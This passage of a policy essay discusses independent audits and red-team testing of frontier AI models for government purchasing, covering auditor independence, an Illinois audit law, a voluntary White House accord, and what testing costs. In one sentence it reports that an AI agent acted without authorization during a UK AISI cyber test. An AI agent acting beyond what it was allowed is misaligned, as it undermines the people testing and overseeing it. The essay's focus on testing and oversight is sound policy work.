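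Another problem is that a lab which chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, much as MORSECORP could decide what to do with its own consultant's findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a requirement for audits, which is a reason to make the supervising body independent of those organisations too.

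Purchasing is one of several ways to get labs to accept audits. Governments could write audit requirements into their buying rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. They could also require frontier labs to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to read the audit, which could partly make up for a purchasing office that doesn't read it.

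### Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits by law from 2028. Unlike an audit clause in a contract, this requirement still applies if a lab gives up government sales. It also means that each agency doesn't have to negotiate for an audit. The main disadvantage for a buyer is the delay, since an agency choosing a model in 2027 can't rely on the law.

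The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is faster and weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary promise of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could appoint a friendly auditor, give it little access and still claim to have kept the promise, and nobody could sue a company for breaking it.

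GSA could give the accord some legal force by copying its promise of an external auditor into GSA's agreements with the six companies. The agreements could specify the level of assurance, the models covered and who receives the findings. Each company would then be contractually required to have the audit, and a knowingly false claim for payment could expose it to liability under the False Claims Act. The companies would find it awkward to oppose an audit they had already publicly promised, though they might well object to the details.

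Annual audits also need to be supplemented with checks during the year. If a lab makes a major change to its model every two months, an audit of one version describes the current product for only about a sixth of the year. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep audits for things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, and automatic monitoring for things that change quickly. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and each finding would lapse when the conditions behind it change. GSA's clause already requires notice of some model changes, which an agency could use to decide when to repeat a test.

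### What outside checking costs

Few people can do this work well. A good test of biological safeguards needs someone who understands pathogens and someone who knows how to trick an AI, and the labs want to hire the same people. Testers also need secure computers. UK AISI reported unauthorized behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 described changes to its security. An ordinary purchasing office shouldn't try to copy these tests.

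Sharing results would make much better use of experts. If 20 agencies each test the same five models, they need 100 tests, but one central team needs only five. Each agency would still have to check its own instructions, filters and search tools, but that would be easier once the central team has done the dangerous part.

Finding one flaw costs much less than showing that serious flaws are rare. At an assumed $200 an hour, UK AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 would have cost $1,200 in expert time, while 5,000 hours of testing would cost $1 million. A buyer with a small budget can therefore catch a bad model fairly often but can't learn much from a clean result. The buyer should at least ask how many hours the testers spent and what they could see.

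Secrecy is the hardest drawback to avoid. The labs let testers see their prototypes and turn off safeguards partly because the testers were there to help fix flaws. If a lab could lose a contract over any flaw, it might stop volunteering that access. On the other hand, the Grok case suggests that a tester with no say over the purchase is easy to overrule. A sensible compromise would be to penalize a lab for refusing the test or leaving a serious flaw unfixed, but not for having had the flaw. The testers could tell the buyer whether the lab had fixed the flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

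A small vendor can't pay for a frontier audit. Testing that costs $1 million would take half the revenue of a company with $2 million in annual sales, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a lab with $5 billion. The cost would be reasonable if the lab paid for the audit of its model and let integrators share the findings with their customers. The integrator would then test only what it had added. If that took 200 hours, it would cost the small company about $40,000, or 2% of its sales, which is still a lot for a firm that hasn't yet won the contract. An agency that wants small firms to bid could pay for those tests itself, or require them only from the winning bidder.
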